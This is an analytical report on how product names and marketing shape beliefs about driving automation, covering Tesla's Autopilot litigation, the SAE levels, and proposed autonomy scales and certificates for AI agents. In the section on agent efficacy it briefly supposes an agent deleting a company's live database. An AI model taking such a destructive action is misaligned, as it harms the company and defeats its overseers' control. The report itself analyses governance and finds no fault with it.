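Many drivers form an idea of what a system can do from its name or an advertisement before they first switch it on. If the idea is wrong, they may take risks that end in a crash. NHTSA's Autopilot investigation found a gap between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do, but did not prove that marketing created the gap. That would require showing that drivers saw a claim, believed it, drove differently because of it and crashed as a result. Good evidence shows that a name can change beliefs, but the evidence that those beliefs change how people drive and cause crashes is weaker.

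### What a name suggests

In *What's in a name?*, Teoh (2020) reports a 2018 telephone survey of a nationally representative sample of 2,005 US drivers. Interviewers asked each driver about two of five Level 2 product names, chosen at random, without naming the manufacturer or describing the system. According to IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48% of those asked about "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or less for each of the other names. Six percent thought they could safely take a nap with Autopilot on, compared with 3% for the other systems.

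Because interviewers assigned the names at random, differences between the drivers are unlikely to explain the result. But Autopilot was already famous in 2018, and some respondents probably recognised it as Tesla's, so the survey measured the effect of the name together with its reputation.

Tesla told Digital Trends that the survey did not represent the perceptions of Tesla owners. The objection is fair because few respondents had driven a car with a Level 2 system. The survey shows people's initial expectations, which owners may later correct.

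A briefing can also shape expectations. In a study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, Singer and Jenness (2020) described the same Level 2 system to 90 people in two ways. Some were told it was called "AutonoDrive" and heard about its abilities, while others were told it was called "DriveAssist" and heard about its limits. The first group expected more of the system. The study changed the name and the briefing together, so it cannot separate their effects.

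### What owners believe

IIHS later surveyed regular users of three systems. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2024) reports results for 200 users of Cadillac's Super Cruise, 202 of Tesla's Autopilot and 202 of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. The table compares their answers with those from the earlier survey, using figures for individual product names from InsideEVs' *IIHS* and Car Throttle's *Using Names Like 'Autopilot' For Assistance Systems Is Misleading, Survey Suggests*.

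| System | Drivers who thought hands-off driving safe, judging by the name | Users comfortable treating the system as self-driving |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 48% | 42% |
| ProPILOT Assist | 33% | 12% |
| Super Cruise | 27% | 53% |
| Traffic Jam Assist (Audi, Acura) | 21% | Not surveyed |
| Driving Assistant Plus (BMW) | 33% or less | Not surveyed |

Super Cruise users were the most comfortable treating their system as self-driving, though they should have been among the most cautious if names determined what owners believe. One likely reason is that Super Cruise let drivers take their hands off the wheel, while the other two systems did not. Its advertising also promoted hands-free driving. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* (2022) describes commercials in which drivers pat their laps and clap along to a song.

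Shared steering may also account for some of the difference. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* explains that ProPILOT Assist lets the driver steer along with the system, while Super Cruise and Autopilot stop steering when the driver intervenes.

The buyers also differed in age and sex. Most Super Cruise owners were over 50, while a quarter of Autopilot owners were under 35. Men were a majority in both groups but made up only about half of ProPILOT owners. People who want a car that drives itself may also choose the brand that seems closest to offering one. The survey cannot separate these explanations, and Mueller and colleagues warn that the results may not generalise.

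The evidence linking drivers' beliefs to their behaviour is mostly self-reported. Super Cruise and Autopilot users were more likely than ProPILOT users to report doing things that took their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road. About 40% of the Super Cruise and Autopilot users also said their system had at some point switched off and would not restart, which happens in both systems when a driver keeps ignoring warnings. Some had mistaken a brief interruption for this lockout, so the true share is probably lower.

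Overreliance does not require a misleading name. NTSB found it in both Ford crashes, and "BlueCruise" does not suggest that the car drives itself.

### What the Key Largo driver believed

A lawsuit over a fatal crash in Key Largo, Florida, examined the driver's beliefs in unusual detail. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S a few miles from home with Autopilot on. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), he was on a two-lane rural road, outside the limits set in Tesla's manual. The software capped Autopilot's speed there at 45 mph, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph.

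He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured. The Tesla had detected the stop sign, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not sound an alert or brake.

McGee testified that he knew Autopilot did not make the car self-driving, that he was responsible for driving safely, and that the car would not stop at stop signs. But he thought it would stop for a parked car. He would have learned nothing new from a disclaimer that the car was "not autonomous", because his mistake was about one particular ability. Just over a minute before the crash, the car had displayed a more relevant warning that cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it.

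It is also unclear whether marketing gave him this belief. Tesla had released a commercial stating that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons, but there was no evidence that McGee saw it. He did not think statements by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had affected his decision to buy the car. He said his beliefs came from information on the vehicle. He also said he had probably watched videos online or on Tesla's website, including one of people driving with their hands off the wheel.

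His experience with the car may have mattered more. In the three months he had owned it, he had received 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot shut off because he was inattentive. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and continued with Autopilot on. Tesla recorded the strikeouts but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

AP's *Looming over two cases threatening Musk's car company is a single question* reports that McGee said at the trial he had "trusted the technology too much". His statement supports a link between what drivers believe and how they behave, though he was explaining his conduct years after a death he had helped cause. The plaintiffs' own experts accepted that he might have reached for the phone and crashed even without Autopilot.

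### What the jury decided

The jury considered whether the car's design was defective and whether Tesla had failed to warn of its risks. Its verdict was not a ruling on the name "Autopilot". *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash* (Stempel, 2025) reported that the judge had dismissed the claim of negligent misrepresentation before the trial. The judge let the warning claim proceed partly because drivers might have trouble finding the risks in a manual on the car's touchscreen.

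In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee, who was not a defendant, 67%. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, and the judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

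Tesla (2025) argued in its post-trial motion that McGee alone caused the injuries, that the car was not defective and that the company had given extensive warnings. It said the jury should not have heard Musk's statements. It also argued that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages against Tesla, or about $128 million.

Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. Business groups supported the appeal in July 2026 with the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). According to the brief, the plaintiffs said the car should also have had a restriction on where Autopilot could run, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The groups reply that these features were not standard in 2019 and that the last could cause needless braking.

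The reply is more convincing for the braking than for the camera, because Cadillac was already using a camera to monitor drivers' gaze when IIHS published its naming survey in June 2019. The appeal was pending in July 2026, and news outlets had reported no ruling by early December.

### California's case against Tesla

In November 2023, the California Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses car makers and dealers, filed accusations against Tesla's licences over the wording of its marketing. From May 2021, Tesla's website had used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". It had also stated that the system was designed to make trips with no action required by the person in the driver's seat, which the cars could not do. After the filing, Tesla renamed "Full Self-Driving Capability" as "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

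After a five-day hearing, an administrative law judge found both names misleading and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The judge wrote that Tesla's naming followed "a long but unlawful tradition" of using ambiguity to mislead consumers, according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026). The California DMV adopted the findings on 16 December 2025 but reduced the penalty, according to its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). It spared the manufacturing licence and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would begin.

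California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) announced on 17 February that Tesla had complied by no longer using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep both licences. The threat of a suspension led Tesla to drop the name there, but nearly five years after the advertising at issue began.

Tesla is still contesting the finding. In a filing dated four days before that announcement, it argued that nobody could buy or use either product without seeing clear and repeated statements that the car was not autonomous. Tesla also said that the DMV had called no consumers as witnesses and had relied almost entirely on one law professor (KFI AM 640, *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute*, 2026). It had earlier argued that the DMV had known about the two names since 2014 and 2016. Tesla wants a Los Angeles County court to vacate the order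 (Konnath, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*, 2026). News outlets had reported no decision by early December 2026.

Tesla's point about witnesses is fair, because the case included no measure of what buyers believed. But a regulator that had to wait for proof of harm could act only after people had relied on the claim. The disclaimers are a weaker defence, because if a message on the screen corrects the impression given by the product's name, the company itself created the misunderstanding.

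Buyers who sue for damages face a harder test, and it can be difficult to prove even that they saw an advertisement. In August 2025 a federal court let Tesla customers sue as a group over a claim about their cars' hardware. *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case* (Tushnet, 2025) reports that the court relied partly on page views, which suggested that thousands of people a month had read Tesla's Autopilot page and blog post. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that an appeals court reversed the decision in October 2026 because there was no proof that all the customers had seen the same statement.

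### Three ways to restrict the words

California, Britain and China have each adopted rules specifically for marketing driving automation:

| Rule | What it restricts | How it decides what is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| California Vehicle Code, section 24011.5 (in force since 2023) | Names and marketing of Level 2 features | Whether a reasonable person would think the car was autonomous |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Terms listed in regulations, and marketing likely to confuse people about whether a vehicle can drive itself | Only vehicles the government has authorised as self-driving may use the listed terms |
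| Chinese industry ministry's instructions to car makers (April 2025) | Terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" in advertisements for driver assistance | The ministry names the terms to avoid |

A list of banned words is quick to apply. Reuters reported China's instructions less than three weeks after a Xiaomi car crash killed three people. But a company can comply with a list and still mislead people by inventing a new word or showing a driver clapping instead of holding the wheel. California's test can cover both, but applying it requires arguing about what a reasonable person would think.

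Britain's Act combines the two approaches. It also gives the listed words a definite meaning, because the government authorises a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally. The marketing rule therefore depends on a separate system for assessing vehicles. In 2025 the government was still consulting on which terms to list, and it planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

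### "AI employees" and the terms of use

Developers of AI agents also use ambitious names and marketing claims. Cognition introduced its programming agent, Devin, in 2024 as the first AI software engineer. Artisan, a start-up that sells "AI employees" for sales work, put up billboards telling companies to stop hiring humans. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it said the product could handle complex tasks from start to finish. Yet the December 2024 version of OpenAI's terms of use required users to check output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate, before using or sharing it.

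These statements are consistent. An agent can finish a job by itself and still get it wrong, and OpenAI also said that ChatGPT agent would ask permission before consequential actions. "Autonomous" also describes today's strongest agents more accurately than "Full Self-Driving" described Tesla's cars in 2021, because agents do complete long tasks without help. Buyers are more likely to be misled about how often the results are right than about whether an agent can work without help.

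"Employee" is riskier because it implies that users can supervise the product as they would a person. An office manager would not recheck every invoice that an experienced bookkeeper had matched, and she would expect the bookkeeper to remember last month's instructions and speak up when something looked odd. If she expects the same of an "AI employee", she may skip the checks she is responsible for under the terms of use.

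Experiments show that descriptions change how people see AI systems. Langer and colleagues (2022) ran two studies, with 397 and 622 participants, in which they varied the term for a decision-making system, such as "algorithm", "computer program" or "artificial intelligence". The term affected how complex participants thought the system was and how they evaluated it, including how much they trusted it. Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) had 310 people talk to a chatbot after telling each of them that it had caring motives, manipulative motives or no motives. Those who expected a caring chatbot rated it more trustworthy.

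Both studies measured opinions, not whether people checked the system's work. A developer could test that by giving two groups the same agent, calling it an "assistant" for one group and an "employee" for the other, and planting the same errors in its work. If the second group caught fewer errors, the name would have weakened supervision.

### Enforcement against exaggerated AI claims

US regulators have used general laws against deception to punish claims that AI can replace a person. DoNotPay advertised its subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. Under a final order in 2025, DoNotPay had to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers, and it may not claim that its service performs like a lawyer unless it has evidence.

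Presto Automation sold software that took orders at drive-through restaurants. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which protects investors, found that Presto had misleadingly claimed its product eliminated the need for people to take orders, when people had to step in on most of them. The 2025 settlement barred further violations but imposed no fine, partly because of the company's finances.

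Both cases depended on a claim that somebody could check. So did the FTC's simpler case against Workado, also in 2025. The company advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the FTC alleged that it was only 53% accurate in independent testing. The claim that a product is an "AI employee" is much harder to disprove because nobody has defined what an AI system must do to qualify as one.

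### Could permitted words depend on a tested level?

A regulator could copy Britain's approach and let developers call an agent "autonomous" only if it had reached a certain level. Without an agreed test, each developer would choose one that suited its product, and two agents with the same label could differ greatly in reliability. Even a fair test result might not apply to the buyer's work, since an agent that does well at programming may be poor at matching invoices.

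A weaker rule that could work now would let developers use any wording but require them to publish evidence for any claim about what an agent can do unsupervised. The evidence would include the kind of task, the error rate and how often a person had to help. This would extend what the FTC already required of DoNotPay. Buyers could then compare an agent's record with the work they have in mind, although many would read only the headline claim.

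Regulators could also forbid developers to advertise that users need not check an agent's work when the developers' own terms say that users must. They could enforce this rule by comparing the advertising with the terms, without having to measure the agent's autonomy. Developers might respond with vaguer advertising, and even accurate marketing would not keep users attentive after months of good results. But the rule would stop companies from profiting by promising unsupervised work while leaving customers responsible for supervising it.

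## What the SAE driving levels classify and where they fall short

The SAE driving levels, the best-known scale for driving automation, describe only what the person in the car is supposed to do while the system is on. The manufacturer assigns the level, and no test can conclusively confirm it. A rule that tied marketing words to a tested level would need a level that outsiders could check, so it could not rely on the SAE levels.

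### Five questions that set the level

SAE International sorts features by five criteria. Put as questions and taken in order, the first "no" gives the level:

| Question | Level if the answer is no | BlueCruise, hands-free |
|---|---|---|
| Does the system steer or control speed continuously? | 0 | Yes |
| Does it do both at once? | 1 | Yes |
| Does it also do all the detecting of, and responding to, events on the road? | 2 | No |
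| Can it always reach a safe stop by itself when it cannot carry on? | 3 | Not reached |
| Can it do all this wherever a typical driver could drive? | 4 | Not reached |

A system is Level 5 if the answer to all five questions is yes. For BlueCruise, the answer to the third question is no, because Ford leaves the driver to deal with whatever the system misses, such as a stopped car ahead when driving at 70 mph. None of the questions is about whether the driver's hands are on the wheel, so BlueCruise's hands-free and hands-required modes are both Level 2.

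The fourth question concerns what engineers call the fallback. A system that drives in motorway traffic jams but asks the person to steer around a crash scene is Level 3. A driverless taxi that develops a fault, pulls onto the shoulder and calls for help is Level 4.

The SAE levels classify a system by the driving it does continuously, so automatic emergency braking, which acts only for a moment, doesn't count. BlueCruise is therefore Level 2 whether or not the driver has switched emergency braking off.

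### The manufacturer's intention decides

SAE's standard describes levels as "assigned, rather than measured". A level records the role the manufacturer designed for the person, and it does not change if the person or the machine performs poorly. Someone who falls asleep while using a Level 3 system is still, in SAE's terms, the "fallback-ready user". A Level 5 system stays at Level 5 after encountering a road it cannot handle.

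The levels also do not measure safety, so under the standard it would be wrong to call a feature unsafe just because it falls short of Level 4.

This approach makes sense because drivers need to know their duties before they set off, and a label that changed whenever a driver dozed off would be useless for deciding who was responsible. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, describes a stated level and operational design domain as the developer's promise to the public. The promise is useful even when the developer breaks it, because others can cite it. The weakness is that a developer can choose to promise very little.

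### Tesla's letters to California

In late 2020 Tesla was testing City Streets, the part of Full Self-Driving that handles junctions, with a small group of customers. The California DMV wanted to know whether the cars were autonomous. In a December letter published by The Deep Dive, a Tesla lawyer replied that the company did not expect any change that would make the system responsible for the whole driving task. He wrote that even the final release "will continue to be an SAE Level 2, advanced driver-assistance feature".

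Level 2 was a fair classification for what the software could do in 2020. Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021) quotes an earlier letter in which Tesla listed things the software could not recognise or respond to, including road debris, emergency vehicles and construction zones. But the December letter also covered a future product. However good the software became at navigating a city, Tesla could keep it at Level 2 by continuing to make the driver responsible for supervising it.

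In January 2021, Elon Musk told investors he was highly confident that a Tesla would drive itself more reliably than a person that year. According to a DMV memo about a March call with Tesla staff, an Autopilot engineer said Musk's claims did not match "engineering reality" (Insurance Journal, 2021).

The same memo shows how easily people mistake the levels for a measure of reliability. It put the reliability needed for "higher levels" at one or two million miles per driver interaction, as quoted by International Business Times. A sensible company might want that record before telling drivers to stop watching. But under SAE's standard, a feature moves up a level only if the company changes what it asks of the driver, regardless of how many miles the feature goes between interactions.

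Many state laws on autonomous vehicles apply only from Level 3 upwards, so a company can avoid them by declaring that a person is supervising. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, calls this the "Level 2 loophole". In *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, he argues that the difference between Levels 2 and 4 is "essentially in the mind of the manufacturer". SAE's treatment of test cars supports him. SAE classifies a taxi being developed for Level 4 as Level 4 even during trials with a safety driver behind the wheel. A Tesla using City Streets at the same junctions is Level 2, although a bystander would see a person watching a car drive in both cases.

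Tesla's letters show that the company itself chose the Level 2 classification, so it could have made that choice to escape regulation, but they do not prove that it did.

### A common vocabulary with a gap at Level 2

The standard has made some work easier by providing shared terms. NTSB and NHTSA both use them, and when NHTSA questioned Tesla in 2024 about Full Self-Driving, it took its definition of the driving task directly from SAE. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for the standard, said in an interview for SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) that critics could not have their arguments without it. Koopman's criticism supports her point, since he needs the terms "Level 2" and "Level 4" to explain what is wrong with them.

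Dividing driving systems into levels can lead governments to regulate only some of them. The US Department of Transportation has issued four versions of its automated-vehicle policy since 2016, and NTSB points out that all four address only Levels 3 to 5. The department may have left out Level 2 because a licensed driver is still in charge, but Level 2 systems are the ones most people can buy. NTSB cites a study of manufacturers that account for 80% of the US fleet, which found that 54% of their model year 2023 cars had lane centring and could therefore run at Level 2.

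The NTSB blames the lack of guidance for safety-critical gaps in design. Nobody can know whether Ford would have followed a federal guideline, but voluntary guidance has worked before. For example, the industry accepted NHTSA's nonbinding guidelines on distraction from in-car screens as a reference.

In 2020 NTSB asked SAE International to work with NHTSA on performance standards for driver monitoring in Level 2 cars. Wendling said the following year that another SAE committee was preparing guidance on driver monitoring. NTSB received no reply to its recommendation and classified the outcome as unacceptable when it closed the recommendation in 2026.

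NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* notes that even companies that build driving systems have sometimes misclassified them in crash reports, listing Level 2 systems as automated driving systems or the reverse. The agency gives no count, and in 2025 it was still working with companies to correct the records. These errors can distort comparisons between the two groups, which also have different reporting thresholds. Companies must report some automated driving system crashes that cause only property damage, while a Level 2 crash must be more serious to require a report.

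NHTSA does not explain the mistakes, but the terms are easy to mix up. In SAE's vocabulary, a "driving automation system" can be any level from 1 to 5, while an "automated driving system" (ADS) must be Level 3 or above. The standard recommends capitalizing the second term to help readers tell them apart. NHTSA's order calls Level 2 systems "Level 2 ADAS". ADAS stands for advanced driver assistance systems, a term that SAE's standard rejects as too broad. The editors who interviewed Wendling for SAE's magazine told her that ADAS and ADS "represent the same thing".

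### Why people read the levels as a ladder

*A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main criticisms of the scale. One, from Stayton and Stilgoe (2020), is that the scale presents automation as a linear progression in which machines replace people and more automation is always better.

SAE says its levels name different arrangements and do not rank them. Its example is airport shuttles on enclosed tracks, which have operated at Level 4 for decades. Building a Level 3 car for open roads in bad weather is much harder, because the shuttles don't have to handle cyclists or snowdrifts. A level indicates little about technical achievement unless the operational design domain is also stated, and SAE's standard requires both for an accurate description of any feature at Levels 1 through 4.

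Still, SAE numbered its categories from 0 to 5, and the machine takes on more of the driving at each level, so readers naturally see the numbers as a ranking. Letters or plain names would have made the intended meaning clearer.

Wendling also defends the standard by saying that it is for engineers and "not really aimed at the general public", but its guiding principles include being useful in law, media and public discourse. The public needs something better. In a survey that Kim and colleagues cite, 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, although no Level 3 car was yet on sale there. The levels had not prevented this mistake, though the survey does not show that they caused it.

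Koopman (2021) argues in *We're Using the Wrong Tools to Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation* that drivers should be able to understand any scheme for classifying vehicle automation from a single picture. SAE's designers tried to draw one, but Wendling said they could not find a way to depict detecting and responding to events, the task that separates Level 2 from Level 3.

### What Level 3 asks of a person

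Critics doubt that a person who has been allowed to stop watching the road can safely take over when a Level 3 system prompts them to. Koopman estimates that someone who has stopped paying attention can take tens of seconds to understand the traffic again.

Wendling replies that a Level 3 car must handle every urgent situation itself and hand control to the person only afterwards, as German law already requires. If manufacturers build cars that way, the objection is much weaker, because the person never has to rescue the car in an emergency.

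The standard's wording is looser than her reply. It calls for "sufficient time" to respond but specifies only "at least several seconds". The person is also expected to notice some faults, such as a broken suspension part, without a request from the car. If the person never responds, the car may have a backup plan such as stopping in its lane, but a car can be Level 3 without one. Two Level 3 cars could therefore behave very differently when the user is asleep.

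### How much Level 2 covers

BlueCruise and Full Self-Driving are both Level 2, though they differ in ability and in how they monitor the driver. Level 2 also includes some systems that share steering with the driver and some that do not. Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2025), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, surveyed owners of both kinds of system and found that they did not always understand what the manufacturer had intended. This is a problem for the SAE scale because it classifies systems by the manufacturer's intent.

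Extra ability can make a Level 2 system more dangerous. Koopman compares a car that stops at most traffic lights with one that stops at none. A driver whose car never stops knows to brake at every light, but one whose car usually stops may quit checking after a hundred successes and then run the next red light. Both cars are Level 2, so a buyer who knows only the level cannot tell which kind of supervision to prepare for.

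Some suppliers call the more capable systems "Level 2-plus". Wendling rejects the term because a person either has to keep paying attention or does not. She is right that a half-level would blur the driver's duty. She also argues that liability and competitors' complaints would deter a company from presenting a Level 2 feature as Level 3. But neither gives a company a reason to stop understating a feature's level.

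Independent ratings can show differences between systems at the same SAE level. Consumer Reports began rating Level 2 systems in 2023, and IIHS began in 2024. The two disagreed about some vehicles, so buyers still have no agreed way to judge how good a Level 2 system is.

### Sorting by the person's duty

Several alternatives classify driving automation by what the person must do. The simplest, proposed by MIT's AgeLab in *Towards a Human-Centric Taxonomy of Automation Types*, distinguishes only between "driving" and "riding". Euro NCAP and Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute use three modes. In assisted driving the driver keeps full responsibility, in automated driving the person must take over on request, and in autonomous driving nobody needs to intervene.

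Koopman separates responsibility for driving from responsibility for safety, so he can describe a car that drives itself while a person remains responsible for safety. His four categories, as listed in EE Times' *We Really Need to Talk About Mode Confusion* (2022), are driver assistance, supervised automation, autonomous operation and vehicle testing. The last category addresses the Level 2 loophole. *Regulating Automated Vehicles with Human Drivers* (2021) argues that companies have used Level 2 status to put autonomous test vehicles on public roads without oversight, and proposes separating test vehicles from ordinary products that resemble cruise control.

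Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 turns the duty into a legal role. A "user-in-charge" is a person in a position to drive a car that is driving itself with government authorisation. Once the relevant parts of the Act are in force, that person generally cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives, but must take over when it issues a proper request. They will keep other duties, such as making sure the car is insured. A licensed operator will be responsible for overseeing any car that needs no user-in-charge.

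The British approach discourages companies from promising too little. If a company does not seek authorisation, its customers remain legally responsible for the driving, and the marketing rules bar it from calling the car self-driving.

People may still be unable to perform a duty that is stated more clearly. Better wording is also hard to find. Kim and colleagues cite research by Seppelt and colleagues (2019) that tested alternative names and found no good ones for Levels 2, 3 and 4. Kim's group itself concludes that devising a clearly better scheme is far from straightforward. That conclusion rests partly on a workshop of seven experts, some of whom were asked to think as drivers, so it reflects professional opinion more than drivers' needs.

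### Seven tests for a scale

These arguments suggest questions to ask of any scale that divides work between people and machines. A "yes" is a pass.

| Test | How the SAE levels do |
|---|---|
| Would two outsiders with the product and its public documents agree on the level? | Not reliably, since a Level 2 car can look like a Level 4 test car |
| Does the level tell users what they must do, and how quickly? | Yes at Level 4; at Level 3 the time to respond is vague |
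| Has somebody measured whether ordinary users can do it? | The standard does not require this |
| Does a developer give something up by claiming a lower level? | Often not, where the law begins at Level 3 |
| Do products at the same level need broadly the same safeguards? | Not at Level 2 |
| Does the label include the conditions of use? | The full description does, but the number alone does not |
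| Does the level change when the user switches to a different feature? | Yes, because it applies to the feature in use |

The first two tests require different kinds of information. A company or a law assigns the user's duty, so testers cannot determine it by measuring how often the machine needs help. A regulator could require both a label stating the duty and a published record of how often people had to step in. Publishing them together would also expose duties that look unrealistic. If a company tells drivers to watch every second, but its record shows that the car needs help once in 10,000 miles, the regulator has good reason to ask how the company expects anyone to keep watching.

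## Autonomy levels proposed for AI agents

Since 2023, researchers and companies have proposed at least ten scales for grading the autonomy of AI agents. Many are based partly on the SAE driving levels, but they grade different things. Some describe the user's role, and others describe the agent's abilities, permissions or code. The same programming agent in the same mode can therefore be Level 1 on one scale and Level 3 on another.

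In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an early scale that grades the AI's role, from tool through consultant, collaborator and expert to "agent", a fully autonomous system at Level 5. According to Lassiter and Bent, Morris's group expected autonomy to rise with capability and matched risks to levels, from declining writing skills at Level 1 to mass job losses at Level 4. Several later scales separate autonomy from capability, because a developer can make even a highly capable agent stop and ask.

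### Grading the user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. By this definition, a simple program that runs calculations in the background all day has high autonomy. Their five levels describe what is left for the user:

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | Control the developer must provide | Example (June 2025) |
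|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request while the user plans | A request or approval before the agent acts | Microsoft Copilot |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work | A way to pass control back and forth | OpenAI Operator |
| 3 | Consultant | Does most of the work and asks for advice | A way to collect detailed feedback | Replit Agent |
| 4 | Approver | Asks only when stuck or before a risky action | Approval requests, with conditions the user can set | Devin |
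| 5 | Observer | Does everything | An emergency off switch | Voyager |

The paper illustrates the levels with one request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI, and keeps the model, tools and computer the same. At Level 1, the user does the research while the agent suggests search terms and summarises documents. At Level 3, the agent drafts a plan, revises it after the user's comments and asks which topics to explore further. At Level 5, the agent delivers a finished report with its own data analysis, and the user can only read its log or shut the agent down.

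Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates, which would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. The developer would apply to an outside body, such as a government institute or a nonprofit, by submitting a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent will not exceed the claimed level. The outside body would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate. The developer would have to renew the certificate after adding a tool or moving the agent to a new environment, though minor changes could go through a faster review.

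Outside testing would clearly improve on the SAE levels, which manufacturers assign to their own systems. But the test that Feng and colleagues suggest measures how much help an agent needs, while the certificate is supposed to guarantee how much help it is designed to ask for. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if its success rate is high enough, the evaluator rates it Level 5. Otherwise a person gives it approvals, then advice, then more help, until it passes. A very capable agent that normally stops to ask before every command could therefore be rated Level 5. For a certificate, it would be better to give the agent tasks in which it ought to ask, and count how often it goes ahead without asking.

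### Adding other dimensions

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the SAE levels into an autonomy scale from A.0 to A.5. At A.2, a person must stay engaged and be ready to take control at any time. At A.3, the system does the majority of tasks but relies on a person for critical decisions, and at A.4 it can do all tasks in certain circumstances. These definitions fit cars better than agents because an agent has no fixed list of tasks, so it is unclear how to judge whether it does "the majority" of them.

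Their more useful step is to grade three other properties as well. Efficacy combines how much an agent can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter. Goal complexity covers how well it can break a goal into parts and balance them, and generality is the range of work it can do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel apply all four to existing systems:

| System | Autonomy (A) | Efficacy (E) | Goal complexity (GC) | Generality (G) |
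|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy score, so a regulator could not use that score alone to distinguish AlphaGo, which can only win or lose a game, from Claude, which can operate a computer.

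The efficacy scale has a gap for software agents. It distinguishes simulated environments, physical ones, and "mediated" ones, in which the system affects the world only through people. An agent that deletes a company's live database fits none of these, because the database is neither a simulation nor a physical object and the agent acts on it directly. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe Claude's environment as mainly mediated but note that Claude can also act more directly. They say their matrix needs refinement.

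### Scoring the code

An inspector could also examine how an agent is built, without running it. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents. Three researchers read the code and scored each application's autonomy as lower, middle or higher on five attributes: the actions it can take, its environment, how its agents interact, how it involves people, and how easily people can monitor it.

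Some of the evidence is easy to find, such as AutoGen's setting for human input, which can be "always", "terminate" or "never". An agent seeks input after every step when set to "always" and does not wait for a person when set to "never". Seven of the ten applications scored "higher" on this attribute, and eight scored "higher" on actions, generally because they could run any code.

The raters agreed reasonably well overall, scoring 0.64 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They agreed about as well on human involvement (0.65) but much less on actions (0.30), partly because developers can add custom tools that are hard to trace. The low agreement on actions is a serious weakness because what an agent can do largely determines how much harm it can cause.

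The pilot also shows that a single autonomy level would hide differences between an agent's scores. An application called GPT-Academic had the highest autonomy score for its actions, environment and agent interactions, but the lowest for human involvement, because it always consults the user. Cihon and colleagues add that the method can't easily compare an agent that asks after every mouse click with one that asks only after trying several tools.

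Code inspection is inexpensive and avoids the danger of testing a harmful agent. Regulators could also use it to learn how much defaults matter. Most developers in the pilot kept AutoGen's default settings, but Composio consistently overrode the default that runs code inside a protected container. Inspectors need access to the code, however, and most commercial developers don't publish theirs.

### Newer scales and their uses

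Companies that deploy agents need to decide how much freedom to give them, however capable the agents are. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for making this decision at ExxonMobil. Reviewers first grade the agent's capability from C1 to C5, which sets an upper limit on its freedom. They then choose an allowed level from A1 to A5 based on the risk, whether the agent's actions are reversible, and how much accountability the company will accept. A coding agent that saves changes to a version-controlled repository may qualify for more freedom than one that sends commands to a chemical plant, because the company can undo a bad software change. Zheng, Dong and colleagues expect most applications to stay between A1 and A3.

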